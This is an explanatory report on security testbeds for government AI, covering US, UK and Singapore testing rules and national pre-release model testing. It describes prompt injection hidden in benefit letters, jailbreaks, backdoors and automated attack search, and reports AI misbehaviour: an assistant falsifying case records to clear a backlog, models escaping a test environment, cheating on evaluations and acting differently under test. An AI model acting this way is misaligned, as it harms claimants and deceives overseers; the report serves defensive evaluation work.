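# Standardised testbeds for security evaluation of government AI systems

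## What is an AI testbed, and what does it test?

An AI testbed is a controlled facility or computing environment, with its own staff, data, tools and procedures, for testing AI systems under known conditions. Governments want testbeds because their agencies buy and run AI, for jobs such as sorting post or answering questions from the public, and need to know whether it is secure. They also worry about what people inside or outside government could do with the most capable AI models. A testbed is standardised when its staff test every system of a kind by the same written procedure, with the same attacks, scoring and report format, so that other people can repeat a test and compare results.

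The US Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* is a bill to set up trial testbeds for AI used by federal agencies. It defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functionality, performance and security. The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses almost the same term differently, for the experimental computers on which its researchers try out new hardware and software.

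In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, opened a testbed in the Senate's sense, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, outside organisations supply original datasets that nobody else can see, each with a task attached, and developers submit models. NIST runs every model on the same data, scores it with the same metric and posts the result under the developer's name. Sequestering the data guards against contamination, in which a model earns an inflated score because its training data included the test. The first three tasks are controlling quantum devices, checking variants in human genomes and spotting emergencies in images, none of which is a security test. The same arrangement would suit a security test, but such a test also needs an opponent, which these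 datasets lack.

### A benefits assistant, and the words for testing it

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a tool that reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents from citizens a day and flags people who may need urgent help, according to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. A hypothetical assistant at a benefits agency could read the letters and also amend the sender's case file, for example by changing an address or bank account, or noting that a medical certificate has arrived. This changes the security problem, because text written by a stranger could then alter a record that determines somebody's income.

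Planning a test of this assistant starts with a threat model, which states who might attack or misuse a system, with what means and for what purpose. NIST's glossary entry for *threat modeling* also covers the defender's side. One threat model for the assistant describes a fraudster who can send letters but has no login and wants another person's payments.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. For example, it might contain two hundred invented letters, forty of them with traps, and give the assistant a point for each trap it ignores. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and look for ways to make the system fail, without a fixed set of questions. They often work with the system's developers, according to NIST's entry on *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. Two testers might spend a week writing letters to the assistant and rewording each one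 that fails to fool it.

Some failures appear only in the computers connected to the AI system. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes a cyber range as a simulated network, with a link to a simulated internet, on which people practise and measure attacks and defences. The network may mix real and virtual equipment. Testers could copy the agency's network onto a range, let an attacker take over the assistant there, and see how far the attacker gets.

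All this work is meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is secure enough for a stated use. One of the definitions NIST collects ties that confidence to a particular security or privacy claim, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI Assurance* includes communicating the result in assurance. An official who approves the assistant only for changes of address needs assurance only about that use.

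### A system in an office, or a model in the world

"Testing government AI" can mean two things. An agency can test a whole system that it uses, including the model, data, tools, permissions and users. Or a national body can test a general model for dangers to the country, regardless of who uses it. The benefits assistant is a system, and the language model inside it is one component, probably rented from a company that sells the same model to thousands of other customers.

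The *American Leadership in AI Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from April 2026, defines AI systems to include software whose AI forms part of an agency's wider business process, but not common products with some AI embedded, such as word processors. In the UK, the Cross-Government Testing Community's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* reserves "testing" for the whole system, including infrastructure, interfaces and data flows, and "evaluation" for the model. It separates the two because, as the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) explains in *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), an AI system combines ordinary technical infrastructure with a model that behaves probabilistically, and each needs its own kind of check.

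That usage is far from universal. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for any set of tasks presented to a model and acknowledges that others call this a "benchmark". The network is an association of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Anyone comparing two governments' reports therefore has to check how each one uses these terms.

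Results from one of these jobs are a poor guide to the other. If the agency's assistant has permission only to read case files, the worst a malicious letter can do is make it leak one. If the assistant also has permission to write, the same letter can redirect money. The model is the same in both cases, so testing it alone could not reveal the difference. Nor can the agency tell from a spotless record with citizens' letters whether the model could write malware for a stranger. National testing bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are responsible for assessing dangers of that sort.

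### Three security questions

An AI testbed tests, among other things, whether an outsider can make the system misbehave or leak data. The typical attack on an AI agent, a system that acts through tools instead of only answering, is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the system reads. Specialists call it agent hijacking when those instructions take over the agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the attack works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, with no clear separation between them. At the benefits agency, for example, a fraudster posts a letter about a change of address. The foot of the page contains an instruction to replace the bank details on another claimant's file, printed in grey type so pale that a clerk would miss it. The scanner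 picks up the text, and the assistant replaces the bank details.

*Can a user do serious harm with it?* Here the threat is the user, and the system may be working exactly as its designers intended. A dishonest caseworker could ask the assistant to list every claimant over 75 who lives alone and has just received a large back payment, then have it write each of them a friendly official letter asking for a "refund" to a private account. For a general model, the question covers a much wider range of harms, including whether it would help someone attack a water company or make a pathogen. Testers of these models want to know the uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI than with other available means, such as a web search.

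*Does the system itself take harmful actions while pursuing a task?* For example, managers might tell the assistant to clear 3,000 open cases by Friday. Some cases cannot close without a medical certificate, so the assistant marks the certificates as received, or closes the files on the ground that the claimant never replied. This clears the backlog, but several hundred people lose their payments, even though nobody attacked the system or meant any harm. NIST describes this risk as models taking actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Its examples include specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. Such behaviour has already caused harm outside the laboratory. PYMNTS noted that in 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

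Official documents group these risks differently. A US government request for information about agent security, in the Federal Register (2026), lists adversarial attacks, models with planted backdoors (hidden weaknesses that somebody can exploit later), and uncompromised models that cause harm anyway. The first two are threats from outsiders, and the list omits the dishonest caseworker. Separate draft guidance for model developers, listed among the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), covered misuse. An agency that carefully followed only one of these documents could still leave a whole class of failure untested.

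### Why a pass on one says little about the others

A defence against one threat can leave an AI assistant exposed to others. A model may reliably refuse requests about weapons and hacking, yet still act on a fraudster's letter asking for a change of bank details, because such changes are part of its ordinary work. Neutralising every hidden instruction in the post would not stop a caseworker from misusing the assistant, since the caseworker can log in and instruct it directly. Even with strict limits on what staff may ask, the assistant could start inventing certificates after receiving a legitimate order to clear the backlog.

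A public competition hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company, provides evidence for part of this. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks got through, but these differences did not consistently match differences in capability. So if a national testing body finds a model too weak to help a skilled hacker, an agency still can't assume that the model is safe from attacks hidden in its incoming post, and it can't assume that of a strong model either.

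Harm without an attacker is harder to test for, partly because it may not recur when testers try to reproduce it. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to the US request by researchers at Princeton, points out that an agent given the same task under identical conditions often produces different outcomes from run to run. Seeing an agent clear the backlog honestly once is therefore weak evidence that it will do so again.

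The answers are not completely independent. A more capable model can do more damage once somebody hijacks it, and some precautions reduce several risks. For example, if the assistant cannot access bank details, the fraudster's letter fails and a backlog job that runs out of control can do less damage. But the International Network still treats red-teaming, human uplift studies and propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) as separate kinds of testing, and these correspond fairly closely to the outsider, the user and the system itself.

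### What a standard can fix

For any of these questions, testers can agree on six things in advance. A shared benchmark specifies some of them and leaves others for whoever runs it to decide.

| What to standardise | Example for the benefits assistant | Does a shared benchmark fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A fraudster who can post letters but has no login | Partly: the tasks imply one, which may not be the agency's |
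| Environment | A copy of the case system with invented claimants and the real permissions | Partly: it supplies simulated tools, not the agency's own |
| Attacks | A set of letters with traps, and a date for renewing it | Only a starting set |
| Effort allowed | Ten days of expert time, 25 tries per attack | Often one try, and no rule on expert time |
| Scoring | A hijack counts when the bank details in the file change | Yes |
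| Report | Success rate for each kind of harm, with margins of error and the model's version | Rarely in full |

The gaps can greatly distort the result. CAISI demonstrated this with AgentDojo, an open-source benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The strongest existing attack had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their goal) of 11%. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also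 worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

The model and the scoring rule had not changed, so one agency could accurately report a result of 11% and another 81% for the same product on the same benchmark.

The number of attempts also affects the result. Across five malicious tasks, CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt, and 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. One that works 57% of the time would be almost certain to succeed, so an average of only 80% suggests that some targets were easy and others resisted nearly every attempt. The rate for repeated attempts matters when a fraudster can send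 many letters, but an agency that blocks a sender after one suspicious letter can give more weight to the single-attempt rate.

Averages across tasks also hide differences in severity. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. Running a malicious program was highly damaging and frequently successful, so an agency would want that result reported separately.

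Testers comparing several products need to choose their attacks with particular care. CAISI found that in the Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but that the reverse did not hold. An attack set developed against a weak model will therefore tend to make a strong one look more secure than it is. The test environment can also distort results, because models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, as the International Network warns. Obviously artificial data, such as two hundred letters from claimants called Test Person, could have this effect.

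The International Network thinks scoring should always be the same across models, but prompts and settings need not be, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less able than it is. If the aim is to find the most that each model can do, a fair comparison requires testers to spend equal effort on each. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI's draft guide to benchmark testing, acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

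Some proposals go further and question whether common tests are the right goal. Tina Huang's 2022 proposal for a federal testbed, published by the Institute for Progress, rejected uniform metrics because uses of AI differ so much, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for tailoring an assessment to each organisation's aims. This objection is much stronger against a single test for all government AI than against a common test for systems of one kind. For example, AI assistants that read letters for a benefits office, a tax authority and an immigration service face similar hidden instructions in similar post. They could share an attack set and a scoring rule, and each agency could add the harms specific to its own files.

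## How do agencies test the AI systems they buy and run?

In the United States, each civilian agency tests its own AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, requires them to test the riskiest systems but lets them choose the tests. The rules are in OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum and kept many of its safeguards.

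### From purchase to signature

Suppose the benefits agency is American and buys its assistant from a contractor. This would be normal, since contractors were involved in 72% of the cases where agencies disclosed who had built the AI they were using, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

The agency's power to test the assistant depends partly on the contract. In its purchasing memorandum, M-25-22 or *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB tells buyers to look for portable data and compatible systems to avoid depending on one supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has gone further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. As Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause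 lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and any other factors it chooses, and suspend the model at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or performance. The clause does not name resistance to attack as a factor, though an agency could add it.

Next, the agency decides whether the assistant is "high-impact". OMB applies this label when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An assistant that changes where a claimant's money goes would probably qualify. Requiring a clerk to approve each change would not automatically remove the label, since OMB recognises that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. But the agency could argue that the clerk's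 judgement, rather than the assistant's output, was the principal basis for the change. If the use falls into a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official has to make that argument in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

If the label stays, the agency must test the assistant before putting it into use, in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". The testing clause does not specify an attacker, a set of attacks, a number of attempts or a pass mark. An agency could meet it by checking that the assistant reads addresses correctly, without testing how it handles a hostile letter.

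Agencies often don't have access to the supplier's code, model or training data. When they don't, OMB tells them either to query the system and observe the outputs, or to give the supplier test data and get the results back. The first method works well for prompt injection, because the attacker cannot see inside the model either. It is much weaker against a backdoor, which may stay hidden until someone uses the right trigger. The second method risks contamination because the supplier has the test data, a risk the memorandum does not mention.

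The agency must also write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review. An official then signs to accept the risk. OMB wants this official to be at the "lowest appropriate level", and preferably accountable for the programme's results. Such an official understands the work, but may also be the person who most wants to clear a backlog. The official must see the reviewer's comments but can sign even if the reviewer objects.

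After launch, the agency must keep monitoring performance and security, train the staff who use the assistant, and give claimants a way to appeal. It must publish an inventory of its AI uses every year. It must also publish a summary of every waiver and of every decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, but none of these duties requires it to publish the test results.

### What ordinary security approval misses

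The assistant needs a second approval because OMB treats accepting AI risk as separate from the authorisation that every federal information system must have. For that authorisation, a senior official decides whether the system is secure enough to operate, using controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The controls include rules on who can log in, what the system logs, and how staff fix known software flaws and respond to break-ins.

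If the assistant runs in a supplier's cloud, much of the evidence comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses cloud services against a selection of the same controls. Agencies can reuse the results. The assessors are nominally independent, but Dudley (2026) pointed out in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that the companies they assess pay them. The small office that runs FedRAMP was an early target of the Trump administration's cost-cutting.

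Most of these controls, even when working as intended, would do little against the fraudster's letter with instructions in pale grey type. The letter arrives through the normal channel and contains no malware for a scanner to find. The assistant has permission to change bank details, so the access controls allow the change that sends the fraudster the money, and the log records it as an authorised action by an authorised account.

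Other AI-specific attacks go undetected for similar reasons. A vulnerability scanner checks software against a list of known flaws, but a backdoor learned in training is stored in the model's numerical weights, so there is no faulty line of code to match. Someone may also be able to extract personal details from a model trained on case files by questioning it repeatedly, without breaking into any database. OMB warns agencies that models may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them.

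Ordinary security work still limits the damage. Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access it needs, so a careful agency would not let the assistant edit bank details at all. The NIST catalogue also includes penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in, but the agency has to know to ask them to try prompt injection.

NIST has been working on this gap. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, including generative AI and AI agents. An overlay helps an agency choose and adjust its controls, but it is not a test, so two agencies with the same overlay could still test their assistants with entirely different letters. In 2025, FedRAMP began prioritising AI chat services for approval, which shortens the wait but does not by itself add hijacking to the assessment.

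The two approvals also leave a gap. OMB's AI rules cover only the functions that rely on AI, not the whole information system around them. The older authorisation covers the system but was not designed around a model's behaviour. Agent hijacking starts in the model and does its harm in the system, so each official could reasonably assume the other had dealt with it. OMB tells agencies to update their authorisation processes for AI where necessary, and an agency that did this well would close the gap.

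### How many systems have agencies tested?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the required practices for high-impact AI or safely stop using it. Neither the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, nor anyone else appears to have produced an audited count of how many systems had completed testing by then. All the public figures are based on agencies' own reports.

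The Brookings study and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a database built from OMB's combined file, both use the 2025 inventories, in which 41 agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses and labelled 445 of them high-impact. For comparison, *AI in Action*, from the federal Chief Information Officers Council, has figures from the end of the Biden administration. The most recent evidence is a survey of 28 agencies just after the deadline, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

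| Source and date of data | Systems counted | What agencies reported |
|---|---|---|
| *AI in Action*, December 2024 | Those affecting rights or safety, under the earlier rules | Impact assessments complete for over 80%, independent evaluations for over 70% |
| AI Analytics, 2025 inventories | All 445 high-impact systems, apparently including some not yet in use | Testing established for 45 (10%), in progress for 82 (18%), nothing stated for 318 (71%) |
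| Brookings, 2025 inventories | High-impact systems in use | Some required risk information missing for over 85% |
| FedScoop, April 2026 | 90 high-impact systems in use at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | All nine compliance fields filled in |

The 10% counts only the systems that agencies said they had tested, so the real share could be well above it. An agency that left the field blank may have tested its system, and a system not yet in use may not need its test yet. The VA's 90 systems alone are twice the 45 in the combined file, which suggests that the file predates the VA's update. The Brookings figure of 85% includes every system missing even one item of any kind.

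Agencies reported independent reviews for over 70% of the relevant systems in 2024, but for only 37 of 445 (8%) in the 2025 file. The drop more likely reflects changes in the rules, the form and the list of systems than discarded reviews. These changes leave the public unable to tell whether testing has improved or declined. A completed field shows that an agency did some testing, but not whether the testing included attacks on the system.

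Some agencies acted on the deadline. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply, and the VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. A NASA spokesperson said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory showed that the independent review was not complete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce (NIST's parent department) had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

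An agency can also avoid the testing duty by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency reasoned that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The Trump administration had made the high-impact label depend on that test alone, whereas the earlier rules also covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. In August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more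 AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Some of these decisions are surely right, since a general office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights. But agencies apply the label unevenly. The VA calls 215 of its 367 AI uses high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services calls 2 of its 447 high-impact. Differences in their work can hardly explain a gap that large. The Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, GAO found, and it identified no high-impact uses. Six months later its inspector general told it to improve its classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

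By contrast, FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. A chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must make the decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year. One waiver, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a document-search tool from independent review even though the Department of Energy did not class the tool as high-impact. Reclassifying a system involves less paperwork than a waiver and lifts every requirement at once, which may be why agencies prefer it. Pilots are also exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer approves them. Agencies list 440 of their AI uses as pilots.

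Audits of individual agencies found thin records. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for taxation reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inconsistently tracked data-quality checks on high-impact models. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses. At the Department of Homeland Security, agents use a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by photographing them. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in October that the department still fell short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

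The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) attributes part of the inconsistency to the design of OMB's memo M-25-21, which leaves implementation to each agency. The VA's breast-exam software and a tax model do need different tests, but that does not explain why agencies should also differ in what they count as a finished test.

### A shared place to try models

USAi, a platform that GSA launched in 2025, is the nearest thing to a common testbed for civilian agencies. According to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), agencies can use it to try generative AI tools without building their own test environment, and to compare products from different suppliers. They can also use it to review tools for security and risk before wider use, as CDO Magazine reported.

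More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026. A GSA official said 60 more would join by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk, although CDO Magazine gave the number as 16. Agencies used the platform for free at first, but GSA planned to start recovering its costs from them in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A small agency with a tight budget might then hesitate to test on USAi, since nobody requires it to.

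GSA specialises in purchasing and has little expertise in attacking AI systems, so in March 2026 it signed an agreement with CAISI, the testing centre at NIST. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes the agreement as support for evaluation on USAi. According to GSA, CAISI will supply tools and advice on method, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and take part in hands-on testing in real federal workflows. CAISI also tests frontier models before their release, so it has more experience with attacks than most agencies.

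The hands-on testing could be the most valuable part. Comparing models on a shared platform can help the benefits agency choose the one that best resists hidden instructions. But the comparison cannot show what happens when that model has write access to the agency's case files, unless somebody builds a copy of the case system. The agreement also does not change OMB's division of labour, so the agency still has to design its own test and accept the risk.

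OMB wants agencies to use an online repository run by GSA to share what they know about buying AI. But GAO found in 2026 that GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including lessons about testing requirements. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it. As a result, if the VA discovers that a supplier's assistant obeys hidden text, the benefits agency may have to discover the same flaw through its own testing.

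### Testing in the defence department

The Department of Defense (DOD) is largely outside this system. M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and DOD does not have to publish an inventory. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. These uses range from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

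DOD has its own directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic tests of the whole weapon, not just its software. For other AI, the department relies on an approach it calls Responsible AI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees how the military services and defence agencies apply this approach.

That office has also experimented with shared red-teaming. In a pilot that DOD announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two possible uses, summarising medical notes and advising on care. They reported over 800 potential weaknesses and biases. Because everyone worked on the same tasks, the department could compare the models and reuse the findings for later purchases.

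GAO's audit suggests that the department is not well prepared for such work. The department has a forum for settling Responsible AI problems, but GAO recommended that the chief AI officer define its members' roles and how often they should meet. GAO also found that the office had not dealt with shortages in its Responsible AI workforce. Under a January 2026 strategy, the department's first priority is speed. DOD argues that trustworthy systems speed up adoption because troops will use what they trust, but testers still need time and staff to establish that trust.

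### Guidance in Britain, a service in Singapore

The UK's cross-government framework of September 2025 gives departments a common way of thinking about tests and separates system testing from model evaluation. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* describes itself as a living tool, "not a checklist or a rigid standard". The centre writes the framework, and each department adapts it, designs and runs its own tests, and passes on what it has learned. CDDO's launch post emphasised questions that a team should keep asking, such as how a system will behave in real conditions and what happens when something changes.

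This approach suits a field in which attacks change every few months, since a fixed checklist would soon be out of date. It also means that two departments can follow the framework and still produce results that can't be compared, for example if one tests its letter-reading assistant with five hostile letters and the other uses five hundred.

Other central documents go further. The UK Government's AI Playbook extended earlier guidance on generative AI to a wider range of systems. CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* sets out a minimum for all departments, with shared evaluation standards and test harnesses, which are programs that run the same tests automatically on different systems. It also includes a register of models and their versions. If departments adopt these parts, the UK will have much of what a standardised testbed needs. However, the document describes how departments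 should work and is not evidence that they already work this way.

Singapore has centralised more of the testing. Its Government Technology Agency (GovTech) offers a shared service, *Litmus*, for testing generative AI applications in the public sector. A department can connect Litmus to its development pipeline, the automated steps that software goes through whenever a developer changes it. For example, if a developer gives the benefits assistant the power to close cases, the pipeline can send the new version to Litmus before any claimant uses it, and the team can hold that version back if it fails.

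The agency also runs Sentinel, a companion service that screens content while an application is in use, according to UNDP's *Responsible AI*. The agency maintains the tests and filters, while each department connects its application, supplies details of its work and decides what to do about a bad result. This gives small departments security tests that they could not have written themselves. Litmus also lets departments customise test scenarios for uses such as chatbots and document processing, according to GovTech Singapore. Customisation makes the tests more realistic but the results harder to compare, unless every department also runs a common set of tests.

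Litmus is still labelled a "proof of concept". If every department relies on one set of tests from a service like this, an attack missing from that set can get past all of them. British departments that design their own tests are less likely to all miss the same attack, although many of them may test badly.

The two approaches and the American one would also differ when a supplier changes the model underneath an application. A pipeline runs when the department changes its own software, so a supplier's update might not trigger it. Litmus can cover this case with regular automated checks. The British operating model lists five triggers for reviewing a model update, with a response based on the risk. An American agency with GSA's new clause in its contract would rely on the supplier to report the change, which could take up to seven days and would happen only if it was a material change for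 the worse. The agency would then have to design a new test itself or find the trap letters from the last one.

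## How do national testing bodies examine the models underneath?

Before the benefits agency buys its assistant, a national testing body may have examined the language model inside it. The United States and Britain each have such a body, and both bodies depend on developers agreeing to hand over their models.

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, and slides from NIST (2025) describe its new role as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI.

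In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). AI developers usually reserve the new term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but CAISSI still tests ordinary commercial models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current remit centres on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

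### The TRAINS taskforce

Judging whether a model's answer would help somebody build a weapon takes knowledge that is scattered across government. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Department of Defense, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency
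- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health

Their fields include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the participants came from more than ten agencies. NIST's March slides (2026) still listed only the founding members, so either several agencies joined that spring or the two lists were compiled differently.

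Taskforce members lend specialists and equipment, develop benchmarks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. The taskforce also passes findings to other national security officials to use in their own work. This arrangement can save each agency from negotiating separately with every developer, but the agencies do not all have to use the same tests.

### A pre-release test, step by step

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement between the model's developer and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's slides, such an agreement gives CAISI access to the model before and after release, lets it share results with the developer in confidence, and waives the developer's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they have to try to break the model's safeguards, which those terms would usually forbid. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements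 by 5 May 2026, when NIST announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match CAISI's new directives.

The developer then provides the model, often in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If the normal version refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether the model is unable to write one or has only been trained to refuse. They use the modified version to measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. They also need the normal version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

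Some developers give testing bodies much more than a model. When UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguard systems, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

The American centre then runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and assesses whether the model could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified environments. Research agreements with outside organisations, including RAND and SecureBio, give the centre access to private benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

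The centre has built a program that uses evolutionary search to find agent hijacking attacks. It generates attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. The testers measure how much of this searching each model withstands, which they could not do with a fixed set of attacks.

Testers also have to check how a model got its score. If a model finds the answer in a file left in the test environment, its success isn't evidence that it can break into a system. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding that models cheated in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

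Finally, the testers give the developer their results in confidence, and government specialists add feedback through TRAINS. The developer decides what to change and when to release the model. The public may learn nothing about the testing, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about it.

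By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that remained unreleased. PYMNTS described all of them as pre-deployment, but NIST's wording could also include assessments after release. The total does not show how demanding the tests were. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the centre would test against, and quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official: "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". For example, a model that cannot carry out an attack alone may still save a skilled team weeks of work, and a test that covers only the model acting alone would miss that.

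### What testers found in OpenAI's agent

Government testers also examine finished products. In 2025, work with CAISI revealed two previously unknown flaws affecting OpenAI's agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. CyberScoop reported that a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

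The attack worked partly through ordinary software and partly through the model. A conventional security team might have dismissed the two flaws, as OpenAI's engineers did, and a benchmark of hidden instructions would not have included them. The published account comes from OpenAI, but a company has little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in its own product.

Voluntary feedback can lead to large changes. American and British government researchers found a universal jailbreak for Claude, a single method for getting past its safeguards on many kinds of request. Anthropic considered the jailbreak so serious that it restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of fixing only that flaw.

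### The classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate channel for testing how well models can hack. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

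The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

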